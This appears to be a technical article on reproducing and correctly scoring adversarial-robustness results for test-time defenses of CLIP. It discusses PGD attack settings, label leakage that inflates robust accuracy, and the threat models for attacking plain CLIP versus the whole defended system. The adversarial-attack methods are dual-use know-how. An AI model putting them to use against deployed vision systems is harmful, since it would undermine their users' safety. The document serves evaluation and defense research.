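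TAPT's released code works but is incomplete. It depends on precomputed values, which TAPT supplies for only one CLIP variant. MAC therefore tested TAPT only on that variant, although most of MAC's experiments used the smaller ViT-B/32. To test TAPT on ViT-B/32, a researcher would first have to compute the missing values, and could not be sure of computing them as TAPT would.

For TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT (another form of adversarial fine-tuning), MAC's designers reused published figures, much as Fu and Zhang did for TTC.

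Three working repositories are encouraging but weak evidence about CLIP defenses in general, because researchers naturally prefer to compare their method with defenses they can run. MAC also used its own attacks, so its success shows that the defenses run, but not that the repositories include everything needed to repeat the original tests.

### What conferences require

Most large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code but do not require it. At NeurIPS, authors fill in a checklist that appears at the end of the paper. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking vision-language models, includes the 2025 checklist. One question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, and authors may answer "No". Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for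 a new benchmark.

NeurIPS does require some reasonable way to reproduce the results. For a new algorithm, this can be a clear explanation of how to rebuild it. Most defenses presumably count as new algorithms, so their authors could meet the requirement without releasing anything.

The checklist says that authors who do release code should give the exact command and software environment for each result, and provide scripts for all experiments on the new method and the methods they compare it with. They should also say which experiments, if any, can't be reproduced. For a defense, following this advice would mean releasing the attack scripts as well.

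The checklist mainly makes authors disclose what they did. Liu and colleagues answered "Yes" on code and "No" on error bars, and the conference accepted their explanation that they had used the same random seed as earlier work and that such papers rarely report error bars.

Hicsonmez and colleagues summarize the rules at other conferences. ICLR, CVPR and ICCV, like NeurIPS, encourage authors to submit code, which reviewers may read but don't have to. ICML tells authors that the availability of code will count in the decision, but it also lets reviewers ignore all supplementary material. In practice, reviewers who open the code mostly look for details missing from the paper. Some reviewers also give authors credit for promising to release code later, although nobody checks whether the code is released.

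Some conferences are stricter. VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. Among security conferences, USENIX Security requires authors to release their artifacts under its open-science rules, according to Rani and Rossow.

### Artifact badges and committees

Several conferences have a separate committee that examines artifacts and awards badges. USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020 and by 2023 offered three badges. "Artifact Available" means that at least part of the artifact is public, "Artifact Functional" means that it runs, and "Artifact Reproduced" means that the committee obtained the paper's results with it.

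In 2022, authors submitted artifacts for 114 USENIX Security papers. The committee awarded "available" badges to 107 and "functional" badges to 98, but reproduced the results of only 65.

Olszewski and colleagues checked these decisions for 19 of the papers by following the authors' instructions, and agreed with the badges for 15. Most of the disagreements arose because the committee had files that the public could not get, or because software packages had since changed. A badge records what worked for the committee at the time, which may not work for someone testing the code a year later.

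It is less clear whether committees have increased the amount of released code. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020 and from 2020 onward, and found no statistically significant change. When they shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, chance alone produced a larger difference in 6.8% of the shuffles.

This is weak evidence that committees don't work. The comparison covered only three years of the new system, and the test seems to have pooled all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had a committee before 2023. Pooling could obscure even a large effect at one conference.

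At USENIX Security, artifacts that had gone through the artifact evaluation committee were more likely to run than those that had not, but Olszewski and colleagues had too few cases for a statistical test. Authors whose code works are more likely to submit it for evaluation, so the committee's review may explain only part of the difference.

Later papers have simplified these findings in opposite directions. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, write that committees did not significantly improve either the availability or the functionality of artifacts, but the original test covered only availability. Rani and Rossow cite the same study as showing that artifact evaluation makes reproduction more successful. This is closer to what Olszewski and colleagues observed, but it leaves out their caution about the small sample.

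Keita and Homan argue that artifact evaluation rarely affects which papers appear, because it is usually optional and takes place after the conference has accepted the paper. They add that a badge for functional code shows only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper.

They propose that an independent service record each experiment as it runs and sign the record, so that authors can't change the numbers afterward. The record would include a digital fingerprint of the code. In the Sabre case, this could have helped settle whether the fourth version produced the published results. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest a simpler process in which authors submit their logs, model outputs and scoring script, and a reviewer reruns the script. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for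 a long one.

Either proposal would make it harder to publish invented or miscopied numbers. But neither proposal would have exposed the original error in Sabre, nor would a badge for reproduced results, because an evaluation that uses a weak attack can still produce a genuine log, a valid signature and a correctly calculated score.

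## Running released code and obtaining the published numbers

Anyone rerunning a defense should first choose the code version, then rebuild the software environment, check the weights and data, and match the published clean accuracy before running the attack. An error at an early step affects every later result and is much harder to find once an attack is running.

### Fixing the version and rebuilding the environment

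The tester downloads the repository and checks out one commit, ideally the last one before the authors produced the paper's results. A newer version may have different default settings and give different numbers without any error message. The tester can usually find these differences in the commit history, which lists every later change to a default value or an attack script. Old code often needs repairs, and the tester should record these separately so that others can judge whether they affected the result.

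The environment is the libraries, drivers and hardware the code runs on. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, describe how quickly it can become obsolete. They tried to reproduce the results of a survey of methods for proving a lower bound on a classifier's robustness, using the survey's own toolkit, VeriGauge.

Running VeriGauge required installing Python 3.7 alongside the system's own version, because it depended on version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, which is not available for Python 3.8 or later. The installer for another library contained a line in Python 2 syntax that had to be corrected by hand. Four other packages had to be found manually because VeriGauge's installation script listed outdated or incompatible versions.

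The toolkit then failed to detect their graphics card, an RTX 4090, because the card's software was too new. They learned that the survey had used a GTX 1080 for all its tests on MNIST, so they got an older computer with that card and set everything up again. This time the program ran out of memory. They doubled the memory to 16 GB and added 64 GB of disk space as overflow, but the program then tried to reserve 18.5 GB on a graphics card that had 8 GB. They eventually got 16 of the original tests to run, more or less successfully.

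Moulton and colleagues recommend containers, which package code together with its libraries. A container would have spared them much of the search for old software, but it would not have solved the memory problem because it still relies on the computer's own graphics card and driver. These failures were obvious, whereas a newer library that resizes images slightly differently may run without errors, and the only sign is a change in accuracy.

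### Checking the weights, data and clean accuracy

If the authors publish checksums, the tester can confirm that the downloaded weights and data are identical to theirs. Otherwise, the tester can compare file sizes and count the test images and classes. Partly loaded weights can leave accuracy near chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. A list of class names in the wrong order has the same effect, but only on the dataset that uses the list.

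The tester then measures clean accuracy without the defense. This test uses no attack or random noise, so the result should match the published one almost exactly. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DOC, a variant of TTC. It reports clean accuracy for undefended CLIP within 0.1 points of Xing and colleagues' figures on 14 of 16 datasets. On PCAM, a dataset of tissue images, the gap was 0.93 points, which is large enough to justify checking the files.

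Clean accuracy can also reveal that someone has loaded the wrong CLIP variant. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, undefended CLIP scored 52.0% in Xing and colleagues' original TTC experiments, which used ViT-B/32 according to *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025). It scored 65.2% in *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used ViT-B/16.

The next measurement is clean accuracy with the defense switched on. If this is the only figure that differs from the published one, the cause is probably one of the defense's settings.

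### Whether sampling error explains the VeriGauge gaps

Moulton and colleagues compared their results with the original ones for five models which, judging by their names, appear to be differently trained versions of one network. All figures are percent clean accuracy on MNIST. The last column gives the standard error for a test on 100 images, calculated from the original figures.

| Model | Original | Reproduced | Gap | Standard error, 100 images |
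|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05 | 95.00 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Adv1 | 98.00 | 98.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89 | 96.00 | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| Adv3 | 83.27 | 78.00 | 5.27 | 3.7 |
| Cadv3 | 35.87 | 28.00 | 7.87 | 4.8 |

They concluded that the larger gaps showed the original study lacked reproducibility and might indicate weaknesses under stronger attacks. These figures can't support the claim about attacks, because nobody attacked the images. Whether they support the claim about reproducibility depends on the number of test images, which the comparison does not give.

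The test most likely used 100 images, although this is only an inference from the reproduced scores. All five are whole percentages. A score of exactly 95% requires a multiple of 20 images, and exactly 98% requires a multiple of 50, so unless someone rounded the scores, the number of images must be a multiple of 100. On the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, each score would have about a 1 in 100 chance of being a whole percentage, so five in a row would be very unlikely.

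The standard error measures how much an accuracy typically varies from one random sample of images to another. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Adv3, with $p=0.8327$ and $n=100$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8327\times 0.1673/100}\approx 0.037$, or 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying the number of images by 100 makes the standard error ten times smaller.

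| Images | Standard error at 83.27% | Gap of 5.27 points, in standard errors | Standard error at 35.87% | Gap of 7.87 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.73 | 1.4 | 4.80 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 4.5 | 1.52 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 14.1 | 0.48 | 16.4 |

About 95% of random samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value. With 100 images, sampling error could easily explain both gaps. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Adv3's about 16% of the time, and one at least as large as Cadv3's about 10% of the time. With 1,000 images or more, sampling error could not plausibly explain either gap. The five models probably classified the same images, so a slightly difficult sample could have lowered several scores at once.

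If the test did use 100 images, the gaps are not good evidence that the original accuracy was wrong. But such a small sample couldn't confirm the original figures either, since it could easily miss a real drop of several points. The formula also assumes a random sample, and a program that takes the first 100 images may not provide one.

### Comparing two runs image by image

The standard error is unsuitable for comparing two runs on the same images, because an unusually difficult set lowers both scores. If neither run involves randomness, even one changed prediction must come from a difference in software, hardware or settings.

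The tester should count the images that only one of the runs classified correctly. Let $b$ be the number that only the original run got right and $c$ the number that only the rerun got right. The gap in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and a simple test of whether it could be due to chance is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose the original run scores 60% on 1,000 images and the rerun scores 58% on the same images. If the runs had used separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, so the difference would look like noise. But if 22 images were classified correctly only in the original run and 2 only in the rerun, $z$ is 4.1 and the difference is almost certainly real.

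The same two scores could also arise with $b=210$ and $c=190$. Then $z$ is only 1, but the runs differ on 40% of the images, so something important has changed despite the similar totals. Looking at those images can help locate the cause. For example, if most belong to one class, the class name or prompt may be different. Readers can't do any of this if the authors release only average scores.

### Running the published attack

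The tester should run the attack on the undefended model first. Xing and colleagues report that PGD-10 reduced CLIP's average accuracy to 2.70% at a budget of 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255. A much higher figure in a rerun means the attack is weaker than the original. The 1/255 budget is the more useful check, because at 4/255 even a fairly weak attack may bring accuracy close to zero.

The last step is to run the defended model. The name "PGD-10" doesn't specify every attack setting, and the paper may not give the rest. Xing and colleagues don't state the step size for their test attack, so a tester has to look for it in the code. Su and Balogh used a step size of 1/255 and a random starting point. If the paper and the script differ, it is best to run both versions and report both results.

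A rerun must also give the attacker the same knowledge of the defense as in the original evaluation. TTC's accuracy is much lower when the attacker takes the defense into account, so a tester who accidentally computes the attack's gradients through the defense should not expect to get the published number.

### What makes results vary for vision-language models

The choice of CLIP weights can change robust accuracy even when everything else stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran TTC on three variants with the same attack. On six datasets of general objects, its average robust accuracy was 43.5% with ViT-B/32, 31.9% with ViT-B/16 and 33.3% with the larger ViT-L/14. On four fine-grained datasets, such as those of flowers and car models, ViT-L/14 did best, at 39.7%. A tester therefore can't correct for a different variant by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

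The order of resizing and attacking matters most for small images. A CIFAR10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so an attacker who changes it before resizing controls 3,072 values. An attacker who changes it after it is enlarged to 224 by 224 controls 150,528 values, with the same budget for each. CLIP's preprocessing also divides the color values by about 0.27. If a script applies the budget after this step without adjusting it, the change to the image is only about a quarter as large as intended.

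Small differences between prompts are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues used "a photo of {}", while Su and Balogh give the example "A photo of a {label}.", which adds an article before the label and a period at the end. Prompts affect both clean accuracy and the attack, so a rerun should use exactly the same class names and punctuation.

Numerical precision has a subtler effect. Programs can run a model with 32-bit numbers or, to save time and memory, with 16-bit ones. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are 1/2048 apart, so a change of 1/255 spans only about eight of them. Rounding can change the prediction for an image that is almost equally similar to two classes. It can also turn a very small gradient into zero, so that PGD doesn't change that pixel. Saving the attacked images as ordinary image files also rounds every pixel to a whole number. Running the same images at both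 precisions would show how much precision matters for a given defense.

Some defenses also vary much more between runs than others. TTC uses random noise, but its average robust accuracy at 1/255 had a standard deviation of only 0.02 points over three runs. Xing and colleagues also tested TTE, which combines the predictions for nine flipped and cropped versions of an image. Its average was 33.28%, with a standard deviation of 3.98 points. At 4/255, its accuracy on the STL10 dataset was 32.56%, with a standard deviation of 11.76 points (full results are in their supplement). A single correct rerun of TTE could therefore miss the published average by several points.

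TTE's average over 16 datasets varied between runs about as much as its result on a typical single dataset. If the random variation had been independent across datasets, most of it would have canceled out in the average. A random choice made once per run, perhaps the position of the crops, probably raised or lowered all the results together.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, makes a run easier to repeat. But an image can still receive different noise under the same seed if the batch size or image order changes. The standard deviation between runs does not measure sampling error. On the 1,880 images of DTD, TTC's robust accuracy varied by 0.25 points between runs, but the standard error from the choice of images was about 1.0 point.

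### TTC's figures in five papers

Four later papers report results for TTC under PGD-10. The original paper used two counterattack steps (the PGD steps that TTC itself runs) at a budget of 1/255 and five at 4/255. The last column averages Xing and colleagues' own results over the datasets in each row. Wang and colleagues give group averages for ViT-B/32, which the table combines into an average weighted by the number of datasets in each group.

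| Paper | CLIP variant | Datasets | Budget | Attack steps | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Original clean / robust (%), same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32, according to Su and Balogh | 16 | 1/255 | 10 | 59.75 | 39.17 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | Same | 16 | 4/255 | 10 | 55.99 | 20.63 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, inferred from clean accuracy | 16 | 4/255 | 10 | 55.63 | 21.22 | 55.99 / 20.63 |
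| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | 13 | 4/255 | 10 | 58.65 | 19.74 | 58.65 / 19.74 |
| Malik and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 12 | 1/255 | 10 | 62.57 | 32.35 | 65.47 / 40.57 |
| Malik and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 12 | 4/255 | 10 | 62.57 | 23.31 | 62.54 / 21.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 1/255 | 10 | 57.2 | 31.0 | 59.75 / 39.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 | 1/255 | 10 | 55.0 | 24.5 | No result for this variant |

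Su and Balogh almost certainly copied their TTC results from the original paper, as Fu and Zhang did in their survey. The clean and robust figures and their standard deviations match the original ones to two decimals on all 13 datasets.

Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence that other teams can reproduce TTC's results. They report robust accuracy 0.59 points above the original result and clean accuracy 0.36 points below the original. Random noise does not explain the difference in robust accuracy. In a separate experiment with five seeds, they obtained 21.43% with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 20.63% and 0.05 in the original. They list four counterattack steps instead of five, which may explain the difference if they used this setting for TTC as well as DOC.

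The averages are close, but results on individual datasets differ more. Jiang and colleagues measured TTC's clean accuracy on OxfordPets at 60.70%, compared with 64.70% in the original. Their clean and robust figures for SUN397, a dataset of scenes, are identical to the original ones, so they may have copied that row.

Malik and colleagues appear to have used five counterattack steps at every budget, which helps explain why their results at 1/255 are below the original ones. Their clean accuracy almost exactly matches the original paper's results for five steps, not those for two. They also report a clean accuracy of 60.12% for TTC on a subset of nine datasets, where the original results average 60.07% with five steps and 63.39% with two.

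Using five counterattack steps would put TTC at a disadvantage against the weaker attack. Xing and colleagues found that too many steps damage the image, and they recommend at most three when the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. The extra steps probably explain part of the 8.2-point gap in robust accuracy at 1/255, but Xing and colleagues show their effect only in graphs, so its exact size is unclear. Some of the rest may come from how differently the two teams treat images that CLIP already misclassified. At 4/255, where both teams apparently used five steps, Malik and colleagues' robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher, and the number of steps can't explain that difference.

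Wang and colleagues' result on ViT-B/16 is lower partly because of the model, since their robust accuracy was 6.5 points higher on ViT-B/32. But that was still 8.2 points below the original. The gap was largest on the four fine-grained datasets, where they report 27.5% and the original results average 47.0%. Their clean accuracy for undefended CLIP also differs from the original, by up to 2.9 points depending on the group of datasets. This suggests that the test images, preprocessing or prompts differed, in addition to any difference in TTC itself.

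Wang and colleagues say they used each defense's original settings, but TTC has different settings for the two budgets. A wrong threshold for starting the counterattack would not explain their results. When Xing and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.15, robust accuracy fell to 31.84%, close to Wang and colleagues' figure, but clean accuracy rose to 61.00%. Wang and colleagues measured lower clean accuracy than Xing and colleagues originally reported.

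Extra counterattack steps could lower both figures, but the drop in clean accuracy doesn't quite match the original results. TTC reduced clean accuracy by about 3.3 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.8 points for two steps and 5.5 for five in the original paper. Finding the cause would require running TTC on ViT-B/32 at 1/255 with different numbers of steps and comparing the predictions image by image with those of both teams.

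## Checking how robust accuracy was counted

A rerun can reproduce every prediction and still give a misleading score, because the score also depends on which images are attacked and which correct answers are credited to the defense. The most serious known scoring error for CLIP defenses is label leakage, which credits a defense for images that CLIP misclassified before the attack. Malik and colleagues describe it in an appendix to their ReACT-CLIP paper.

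### How an attack gives away the correct label

PGD uses the correct label, because it works by lowering the model's probability for that class. Some evaluations run it on every test image, including those that CLIP already gets wrong. Suppose CLIP mistakes a photo of a cat for a dog:

1. The evaluation script attacks the photo anyway. It computes the gradient for "cat" and moves the image's feature farther from the "cat" prompt.
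2. The defense estimates which way the attack moved the feature and pushes it back, often by more than the attack moved it.
3. The feature ends up closer to "cat" than it was originally, and CLIP answers "cat".
4. The script counts the photo as successfully defended.

The correct answer came from the attack, which used the label to choose its direction. A real attacker would have left the photo unchanged, and the system would probably have answered "dog".

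Let $c$ be plain CLIP, $h$ the defended system and $x_i'$ the attacked version of image $x_i$. Accuracy over all attacked images is the sum of two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i')=y_i]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=y_i}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i')=y_i]}_{\text{true robustness}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ne y_i}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i')=y_i]}_{\text{label leakage}}$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

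| | CLIP right before the attack | CLIP wrong before the attack | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 665 | 335 | 1,000 |
| Right under attack, with the defense | 400 | 60 | 460 |

A paper that counts all the images reports 46% robust accuracy, but the defense has earned only 40%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported a related effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Models trained on a simple one-step attack could be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because they had learned to recognize the label from the pattern of the attack. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks such as PGD, probably because their changes are less predictable. The CLIP effect occurs with PGD and requires no training, because the defense is designed to reverse whatever changes the attack made.

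### Evidence from AOM and DefendCLIP

Malik and colleagues measured leakage in two earlier defenses, AOM and DefendCLIP. Tong and colleagues introduced AOM in 2025. Like ReACT-CLIP, it moves an image's feature past the average feature of its noisy copies, but it uses the same amount of noise for every image. DefendCLIP applies the same correction, but only to images whose features move much more under strong noise than under weak noise.

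They attacked every image in 12 datasets and tried many settings of this correction. At the strongest setting, which moves the feature 2.4 times the distance to the average, accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at a budget of 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. Plain CLIP has 66.5% accuracy on the same images without an attack. A defense built on CLIP should not do so much better under attack than CLIP does without one, and it should not do best against the largest budget.

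Judging by its accuracy on each dataset, CLIP initially misclassified about 42,700 of the 142,606 test images. At its peak, the correction fixed roughly two-thirds of these. When Malik and colleagues counted only the images CLIP originally classified correctly, no setting scored above 66.5%.

They also ran a control that applied the correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first. Almost none became correct, compared with tens of thousands after an attack. The images and the correction were the same in both cases, so the information about the correct class must have come from the attack.

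The 85.3% figure does not describe either published defense, because both move the feature only 1.2 times the distance to the average. At DefendCLIP's published settings, leakage added 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. At the larger budgets, the correction is too weak to recover many images, whether or not CLIP had classified them correctly.

### DefendCLIP's published and rescored results

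DefendCLIP's own results allow a rough check of these numbers. Brahma and Biswas report those results in the supplement to *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*. The table compares DefendCLIP's results with the rescored results from Malik and colleagues, who attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly. All figures are for PGD-10 at 4/255.

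| Dataset | CLIP wrong on clean images (%) | Published robust accuracy (%) | Rescored robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 57.4 | 37.86 | 19.90 | 17.96 |
| CIFAR100 | 42.8 | 45.34 | 34.40 | 10.94 |
| CIFAR10 | 15.0 | 77.77 | 70.13 | 7.64 |
| DTD | 59.4 | 25.53 | 21.86 | 3.67 |
| Flowers102 | 34.6 | 43.97 | 40.66 | 3.31 |
| Caltech101 | 14.3 | 74.40 | 71.56 | 2.84 |
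| Caltech256 | 18.3 | 64.22 | 62.35 | 1.87 |
| OxfordPets | 12.6 | 74.73 | 73.29 | 1.44 |
| Food101 | 16.1 | 49.26 | 48.30 | 0.96 |
| FGVCAircraft | 79.9 | 10.02 | 9.24 | 0.78 |
| STL10 | 3.6 | 85.96 | 85.55 | 0.41 |
| StanfordCars | 47.9 | 24.66 | 24.98 | −0.32 |
| Average | 33.5 | 51.14 | 46.85 | 4.29 |

The average gap of 4.3 points is close to the 4.5 points of leakage that Malik and colleagues measured directly. But the two columns come from separate runs, so scoring may not explain every difference. The row for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, is the least reliable because DefendCLIP's clean accuracy on it also changed, from 31.11% in the original to 37.30% in the rerun. Without EuroSAT, the average gap is 3.0 points.

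Malik and colleagues say that leakage is largest on datasets where CLIP does poorly, since these have the most misclassified images. The table supports this only in part. CLIP gets 80% of the aircraft images wrong, but the gap there is less than one percentage point, because DefendCLIP gets few aircraft images right under attack and so few can leak.

Readers could have noticed a problem in the original results even without the rescoring. On EuroSAT, DefendCLIP's accuracy is higher under attack (37.86%) than without one (31.11%).

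### Independent evidence

Malik and colleagues designed a competing defense, and their rescoring lowers the results of its closest rivals. But the stricter rule probably lowers ReACT-CLIP's results too, because leakage grows with the strength of the correction, and ReACT-CLIP applies a stronger correction than DefendCLIP. The AOM and DefendCLIP teams do not appear to have replied publicly.

The best independent evidence is nine months older and comes from Su and Balogh's ATAC, which estimates how to correct an image's feature by comparing it with those of five flipped or rotated copies. On 13 datasets, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, while plain CLIP averaged 62.57% on clean images. At least 18 points of ATAC's accuracy must therefore have come from images that CLIP originally got wrong. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, ATAC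 scored 65.55% under attack and CLIP scored 15.25% without one, so leakage accounts for at least 50 points.

Su and Balogh noticed that such results should be impossible and suspected that the attack relied too heavily on the correct label. They tested this on six datasets by changing how much the attack used it:

| Attack | ATAC's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.36 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74 |
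| PGD that stops once CLIP is wrong | 54.13 |
| PGD that moves the feature in any direction, without using a label | 37.51 |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 35.44 |

The second row is the clearest sign of a faulty score. ATAC scored 98.25% on CIFAR10 at a budget of 127.5/255, which is half the pixel range. True robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't be above 10% at that budget. Sabre's results on MNIST were impossible at the same budget.

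Su and Balogh conclude that robust accuracy no longer exceeded clean accuracy once they limited the use of the correct label. Their results support this except for ATAC on DTD, where accuracy was 49.73% against the attack that stops early and 38.46% on clean images. The script may have taken one step on each image before checking whether CLIP was wrong, which would still have revealed something about the label.

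The AutoAttack results fit the same explanation. On these six datasets, ATAC scored 60.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, almost the same as CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%. The standard AutoAttack program skips images that the model already misclassifies, so those images can't add to robust accuracy.

This strongly supports the mechanism, particularly because Su and Balogh had no incentive to find a flaw in their own best result. They did not separate the images by whether CLIP originally classified them correctly, so their work does not confirm the exact amount of leakage in DefendCLIP.

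### A stricter way to count

Attacking only the images that CLIP classified correctly still leaves some impossible results. In the rescored results, AOM's accuracy is 55.86% under attack at 1/255 but 50.60% on clean images, and it is higher under attack on all 12 datasets.

AOM corrects every image, attacked or not, and this makes it misclassify some unattacked images that CLIP would have classified correctly. If someone attacks one of these images first, AOM may reverse the attack and classify the image correctly. An attacker who wanted AOM to fail would therefore leave these images unaltered, so AOM's true robust accuracy is at most 50.60%.

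Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacking the model's predicted class instead of the correct class. This would stop leakage from images that CLIP misclassified, but it would not solve AOM's problem, because the two classes are the same for images that CLIP classified correctly.

A better rule is to attack every image and count it only if the defended system is right both with and without the attack:

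$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(x_i')=y_i]$$

This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, because leaving an image unaltered is always within the attacker's budget. In the invented example, suppose the defended system misclassifies 30 of the 400 credited images without an attack. If it also misclassifies all 60 leaked images when they are unattacked, the score falls to 37%.

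The stricter rule also covers images that plain CLIP gets wrong but the defended system gets right. Malik and colleagues say they ran all the images that CLIP misclassified through each defense without attacking them. On EuroSAT, TTC raised clean accuracy from 42.59% to 53.13%, so it corrected at least 10.5% of the images. If these counted as correct, they made up nearly half of TTC's 22.55% robust accuracy at 4/255. This could also explain why TTC scored 9 points higher on EuroSAT than in the original paper.

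But DOC, the variant of TTC, scored 2.32% on EuroSAT at 16/255. Its clean accuracy there was almost the same as TTC's, so it should also have scored at least 10.5% at every budget. Either DOC ran with different settings at 16/255, or some images were not scored as the paper describes. The predictions for each image would show which explanation is correct.

### Subsets and averages

Researchers often test on part of a dataset to save time, and the choice of images can affect the results far more than the defense's settings. Su and Balogh compared different flips and rotations on 1,600 randomly chosen images from each of five datasets. Plain CLIP had 68.38% clean accuracy on the Caltech101 sample and 85.66% on the full test set. The standard error for a random sample of this size is about 0.9 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The sample may have contained a different mix of classes.

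ATAC's robust accuracy was 19 points lower on the sample than on the full test set for Caltech101, and 8 points higher for OxfordPets. A result from a sample is therefore comparable only with other results on the same images, and authors who evaluate on a sample should publish the image IDs.

Leaving out datasets can also change an average. Malik and colleagues ran their longer and more varied attacks on nine of the 12 datasets, omitting EuroSAT, Caltech256 and Food101. This choice seems harmless, since DefendCLIP averages 46.85% on all 12 and 47.96% on the nine under PGD-10 at 4/255. But its published results average 48.73% over 15 datasets and 51.14% over the 12 in the table above, so two papers can report different averages for a defense even if every individual result agrees.

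Counting each image equally, instead of each dataset, would raise DefendCLIP's rescored average from 46.85% to 47.7%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a defense that does unusually well or badly on the biggest datasets.

### The worst attack for each image

A paper can also report accuracy under the worst attack for each dataset. This score falls between the lowest average under any one attack and the stricter score, which uses the worst attack on each image.

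Su and Balogh's last two attacks show how much the method of combining results could matter. The lower of ATAC's two average accuracies under these attacks is 35.44%. Taking the lower accuracy for each dataset before averaging gives 34.89%. Counting an image only if it is classified correctly under both attacks could give an average from 13.6% to 34.9%, assuming that both attacks used the same images.

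If a defense is right on a share $a$ of the images under one attack and $b$ under another, it must be right under both on at least $a+b-1$ of them. This lower limit is 73.08% for STL10, where the two accuracies are 84.88% and 88.20%. It is zero for four of the six datasets, so the published averages give very little information about how much the two sets of correctly classified images overlap.

AutoAttack looks for an attack that works on each image, but only against the model it is given. Malik and colleagues ran it on plain CLIP, so it stopped once an altered image fooled CLIP, even if that image would not have fooled the defense.

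### Tuning on the test data

A defense's settings should be chosen using data that isn't used to calculate the final score. Otherwise, the designers may choose settings that happen to suit the test images. Su and Balogh compared settings on samples from six of their datasets. Brahma and Biswas plotted how DefendCLIP's threshold affects results on their test datasets, and Malik and colleagues compared thresholds by their average results across all 12 of their test datasets.

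The harm is probably modest when one setting has to work for thousands of images across many datasets. ReACT-CLIP was also calibrated on Caltech256, but removing that dataset changes its lead over DefendCLIP at 4/255 by less than 0.1 points.

Tuning a defense by a wrong score can leave its designers with a worse defense as well as an inflated result. With leakage included, accuracy kept rising as Malik and colleagues strengthened the correction, so anyone tuning by that score would choose the strongest correction available.

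### Checks that need only saved predictions

All these problems are easy to check if the authors save a table with one row per test image. Each row needs an image ID, the correct label, and the classes that plain CLIP and the defended system predict without an attack and under each attack. The tester then doesn't need a graphics card or the defense's code.

- Recompute the published score for each dataset, then the average. This catches simple mistakes. Brahma and Biswas list a gain of 49.2 points on EuroSAT, where CLIP had 0% and DefendCLIP had 37.86%, although their overall average is correct.

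- Count the images that the defended system got right under attack but plain CLIP got wrong without one. If the evaluation attacked every image, this is the leakage.

- Count every image that the defended system got wrong without an attack as wrong under attack too, but keep it in the total. The score should not change. If it falls, the original gave credit for images on which an attacker could have succeeded by doing nothing.

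- Count an image as correct only if the defended system withstood every attack on it, including those at smaller budgets.

- Compare the image IDs with the full test set. If some are missing, check whether plain CLIP is equally accurate on the images that remain.

- Recompute the average without any dataset used for tuning. If the authors saved predictions for several thresholds, choose the threshold on all but one dataset, score the remaining one, and repeat for each dataset.

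## Attacking the defense as a whole

Even a correctly counted score depends on which system the attack targeted. For most CLIP test-time defenses, the published score comes from images crafted against plain CLIP, without the defense. Attacking CLIP and the defense together can give a much lower score.

### Two threat models

Let $c$ be plain CLIP and $h_\rho$ the defended system, where $\rho$ stands for the random choices that the defense makes on one run, such as noise or crops. An attacker who knows CLIP but not the defense looks for the change

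$$\delta_{\text{plain}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(c(x+\delta),y)$$

The tester then passes the altered image through the defended system and scores the answer. An attacker who knows the whole system looks for

$$\delta_{\text{whole}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[L(h_\rho(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

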